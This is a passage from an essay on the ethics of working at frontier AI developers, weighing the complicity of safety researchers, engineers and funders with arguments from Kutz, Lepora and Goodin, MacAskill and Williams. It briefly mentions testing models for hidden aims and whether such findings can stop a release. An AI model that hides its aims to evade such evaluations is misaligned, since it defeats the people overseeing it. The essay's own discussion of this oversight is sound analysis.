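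It also matters how proximate a contribution is to the wrong, how hard it is to reverse, and whether the contributor helped make the plan. A contribution is less proximate when many chance events and other people's choices lie between it and the wrong. Two scientists who work on a nuclear bomb are both complicit, for example, but one might have helped plan the project while the other does technical work to order, purely for pay.

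### A researcher, an engineer and a supporter

Part of the safety researcher's job is to make the next model follow instructions. If she called this pure safety research, she would, like Miriam, be leaving out why the company pays for it. On Kutz's view, she is probably complicit in whatever is wrong with making the model.

The researcher's tests for hidden aims in models are different if a bad result can stop a release. A factory inspector who can halt the production line isn't trying to produce as much as possible, even though the factory employs him. But if the company releases its models whatever she finds, she can't coherently describe herself as someone who keeps dangerous models from the public, and she fails Pauer-Studer's test.

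Lepora and Goodin's approach suggests that a safety researcher bears a modest amount of blame. She knows that she contributes, but if her replaceability, r, is between 0.5 and 0.9, the centrality of her work is roughly 0.1 to 0.5. She also didn't make the company's plan and doesn't share its aim of staying ahead of its rivals.

An engineer on the team that trains the company's main models has fewer defences. One of Kutz's examples of complicity is helping to design a car that the manufacturer knowingly sells with a dangerously defective fuel system. The engineer and his colleagues intend to produce a more capable model together, so he takes part in whatever is wrong with producing it. Saying that he sees nothing wrong with it would be a weak defence, because Lepora and Goodin also hold people responsible for what they should have known, and the heads of these companies have publicly warned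 about the danger.

Lepora and Goodin distinguish accomplices from co-principals, whose actions are part of the wrong itself. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* gives the example of co-principals who work as consultants, customising and installing a biometric database so that an oppressive regime can track innocent people. If building the model is itself the wrong, the engineer is a co-principal, and a high r hardly reduces his blame. If the wrong is instead the decision by the company's leaders to release the model, he is only an accomplice, and his replaceability does lower his blame.

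Outside supporters include shareholders, people who funded the company in its first year and people who speak up for it in public. Someone who buys shares from another investor gives the company no money. On Gardner's view, that person contributes only if the purchase helps in some other way, perhaps by raising the price of the shares the company uses to pay its staff. An early funder contributed much more and can't take it back. But many other people made decisions between that funding and any dangerous model, which reduces the funder's share of the blame.

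Public support is harder to assess. Kutz discusses the US government lawyers who wrote memoranda justifying brutal interrogations after the attacks of September 2001. Many of the abuses would probably have happened without the memoranda, and some may have happened before the lawyers wrote them. Kutz still thinks the torture taints the lawyers, because they tried to provide cover for it. A respected scientist who tells the public that a reckless company is careful also provides cover. Gardner would ask whether the endorsement affected what the company did.

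### Whether anyone ends up worse off

MacAskill accepts that it is usually wrong to harm some people to help others, even if more people gain than lose. For example, a surgeon must not kill one patient and use the organs to save five others. But he thinks many controversial jobs differ from this case because they meet one of two conditions.

One condition is that the job makes none of its supposed victims worse off. In the petrochemical example, Sophie adds nothing to total emissions, and her donations help some of the world's poorest people. MacAskill argues that the people most exposed to climate change would all ask her to take the job if they were well informed, because they might benefit and would not risk being made worse off.

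Almost no job at a frontier developer strictly meets this condition. If r is less than 1, the researcher brings dangerous AI slightly closer, and there is a tiny chance that this kills everyone.

Under a weaker version of the condition, all that matters is whether each person's overall risk rises or falls. AI is a simpler case than climate change in one respect, because acceleration endangers the same people whom safety work protects. In the illustrative figures, the researcher lowers everyone's risk of death by a net 2.1 in a million. Her safety work acts like a carbon offset, and MacAskill thinks that offsetting more than one emits leaves nobody worse off. But if her safety work achieves only a tenth as much as assumed, she makes all eight billion people slightly worse off. Nobody can measure whether she raises or lowers the risk overall, whereas people can at least check how much carbon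 an offset removes.

A safety researcher can lower someone's risk without having their consent. MacAskill asks what well-informed people would want, but they disagree about how dangerous AI is and whether safety researchers inside the companies reduce the danger, so only some would ask her to take the job. Someone with an illness that AI might soon cure could want her to speed up AI.

MacAskill compares his harmless jobs to a case invented by the philosopher Bernard Williams. Jim, a visitor to a South American town, meets a captain whose men are about to shoot 20 prisoners. The captain offers to let 19 of them go if Jim shoots one himself. The prisoners and the other villagers understand the offer and beg Jim to accept, but nobody can speak for the whole world as they speak for themselves.

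If a safety researcher stays away, the companies still impose the risk without anyone's consent. The lack of consent is a strong objection to what the companies do, but a much weaker one to her joining them if her work really does reduce that risk.

### Foreseen harm and Oskar Schindler

MacAskill's other condition covers jobs that do leave some people worse off. The harm must be a side effect that the worker foresees but doesn't intend, and the good must outweigh it. His example is a trader whose wheat speculation earns money for charity but makes prices less stable for the world's poor.

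If she does less harm than the trader who would have replaced her, she is like someone who diverts a runaway train from a track with five people on it to a track with one. If she does as much harm or more, she is like a pilot who bombs an ammunition factory to end a war early, knowing that some civilians will die. In that case, the good has to be considerably greater than the harm, since it doesn't seem right to MacAskill to kill 100 civilians as a side effect of saving 101.

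Practically everyone in AI meets the requirement about intentions, since nobody at a frontier developer is trying to cause a catastrophe. The requirement therefore doesn't distinguish the safety researcher from the engineer or the chief executive, and whether their work is justified depends on how far the good outweighs the harm.

In the illustrative figures, the researcher saves 3.3 expected lives for every expected death. MacAskill doesn't specify a minimum ratio, but 3.3 might be high enough. Discounting both the lives saved and the deaths by the same r leaves the ratio unchanged, so replaceability helps her here only if P3 is true.

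MacAskill's real-life example is Oskar Schindler, who ran factories that made mess kits and later ammunition for German soldiers in the Second World War. He used the money from the factories to save 1,200 Jews, and he deliberately ran them less efficiently than someone else would have. MacAskill thinks that anyone who argues against taking harmful jobs has to explain why people admire what Schindler did.

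Schindler's example shows that it can be right to work for a terrible organisation. But it gives little support to the idea that harm counts for less if others would have done it anyway. People admire Schindler for saving lives and for producing less for the army than he could have, and they would not admire a manufacturer who supplied it efficiently and pointed out that somebody else would have done the same.

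A safety researcher who wanted to follow Schindler's example fully would have to do some of her work badly on purpose. That would mean deceiving her colleagues, and if the company found out, it would have good reason to stop trusting its safety staff. She also has much weaker evidence than Schindler had. He knew whose lives he was trying to save, and we judge him knowing that he succeeded, whereas she has to decide using estimates that may be wrong by a factor of ten.

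### George and the weapons laboratory

Bernard Williams presents the case of George in *Utilitarianism* (Smart and Williams, 1973; abridged in Williams's *Against Utilitarianism*), where he criticises the view that the right act is the one with the best consequences. George has just completed a doctorate in chemistry. His poor health limits the jobs he can do, and the strain of his wife going out to work is harming their small children. An older chemist can get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical warfare. George opposes chemical warfare, but if he refuses, the job will go to another man who is likely to pursue the research with more zeal.

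If only the consequences matter, George should accept. His family will be better off and the research will go more slowly.

Williams objects that this way of thinking leaves out the idea that each of us is specially responsible for what we do ourselves. It makes George just as responsible for research he could have prevented as for research he carries out. It also treats his horror of the work, which expresses his belief that the work is wrong, as only an unpleasant feeling to be weighed against his salary and his children's happiness. Williams thinks that people who come to see such feelings only as discomfort lose their sense of who they are morally, and so lose their integrity in the most literal way.

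Williams also says the captain would be lying if he told Jim that Jim's refusal left him no alternative to shooting all the prisoners, because shooting them is the captain's own plan. Williams is more interested in how that plan affects Jim's decision. The replaceability argument can affect careful people in a similar way. The more reckless the person who would otherwise take the job, the stronger a careful person's reason to take it, so an industry full of reckless people could end up recruiting everyone who objects to it.

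MacAskill has two answers to the integrity objection. The first is that many people have no deep commitment against the job in question. Young people in particular may still be working out what they believe. This could apply to a student choosing between finance and medicine, but hardly to someone who has spent years on AI safety because she fears what the companies are building. An engineer who has never thought about the danger betrays no commitment by joining, but joining could still be wrong.

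The second answer is that the commitment may depend on a mistake. A climate campaigner may hate the idea of working for an oil company because such work usually makes climate change worse. But if she could do more to limit climate change by working there and donating her pay, MacAskill thinks integrity requires her to change her mind about the job. He cites Friedrich Engels, who hated both capitalism and his family's business but worked there to pay for Karl Marx's research and printing. MacAskill thinks this showed more integrity than refusing such a job would have.

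This answer applies better to AI. If the researcher avoids frontier developers only because she wants to prevent a catastrophe, and joining one would make a catastrophe less likely, integrity gives her no reason to stay away. But this depends on her estimates being right. She may also have a commitment that doesn't depend on results, such as never helping to build something that could kill everyone. She can keep that commitment while accepting that joining would lower the risk, just as a surgeon can refuse to kill one patient to save five without being wrong about how many would live.

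Engels is also a better model for someone who takes a job in order to donate than for a safety researcher, because he could support the cause with his pay even if his work did nothing for it. The researcher's own work makes the company's product both better and safer. She is more like a communist whom the firm hires to improve conditions for its workers, which would make their lives better but a revolution less likely.

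After these answers, integrity is still a reason to refuse, but other reasons can outweigh it. Williams thought Jim should probably shoot the prisoner, though he denied that this was obvious. But Jim can be fairly sure of saving 19 people, while the researcher in the illustrative figures has a net chance of only about two in a million of saving everyone. Someone who finds the work abhorrent could reasonably turn it down at those odds. MacAskill's argument is consistent with this, because he ranks careers by how much good they do and leaves open what anyone is obliged to do.

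If she takes the job, integrity should still affect how she thinks about the acceleration. Because she is causing it, she should look for ways to reduce it and be prepared to defend her work to the people it puts at risk.

### How the job can change the person

These arguments assume that people's values won't change after they take the job. MacAskill concedes that people can lose their ideals when their colleagues have a different moral outlook. A commenter on *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety* defended taking such jobs partly by assuming that nobody would talk the newcomer out of caring about safety. Rogero, however, warns in *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, under the heading "You Will Be Assimilated", that the pressure to advance AI can distort how a company's employees think.

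Some of that pressure comes from pay. Suppose the researcher owns $5 million of the company's shares and expects a six-week pause in training to lower their price by 4 per cent, which would cost her $200,000. This could influence her even if she isn't greedy, because she has to estimate r and the value of her safety work and can't observe either. If the evidence suggests that r is 0.5 and she persuades herself that it is 0.9, she will underestimate her acceleration by a factor of five. Owning shares also gives her a reason to want the company's plan to succeed, which makes it harder to say that she doesn't share its purpose.

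Her work may change too. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* points out that managers can tell staff to do research they never signed up for, and that those who refuse can lose their jobs. But managers often don't need to give an order. Lepora and Goodin distinguish between people who accept a plan and do exactly what it requires, and people who adopt it and respond to whatever their colleagues need. A safety researcher who stays late to help the training team rescue a failed run is starting to adopt the plan. Her colleagues will like her for it, and she may enjoy the work more than her own research.

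Limits on speech can also affect her judgement. If she can't discuss what she knows with outsiders, most of the people who can challenge her views will work for the same company. If she often represents the company in public, she will get more practice defending it than criticising it. She might also give warnings that the runner-up might not, so the case for P3 is weaker if she isn't free to give them. Carlsmith at least settled what he could publish before he joined Anthropic.

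Even a modest risk of such changes can outweigh the benefit of a job. In an earlier example, the researcher's mix of projects did 1 unit of good when r was 0.9. If she would instead do 4 units of harm after losing her concern for safety, a 20 per cent chance of losing it would reduce the expected benefit to zero.

MacAskill suggests trying a lucrative career for a year or two to find out how serious the risks are. This is a better way to learn about burnout, another danger he discusses, than about corruption, because people usually notice when a job makes them miserable, but the job may change the judgment they would need to recognize corruption. He also suggests announcing one's intentions publicly, so that abandoning them would be embarrassing. Before starting, a safety researcher could list what would make her leave, such as the company releasing a model that her team had found dangerous.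 She could then give the list to a friend who owns no shares in the company and ask the friend to remind her of it every few months.
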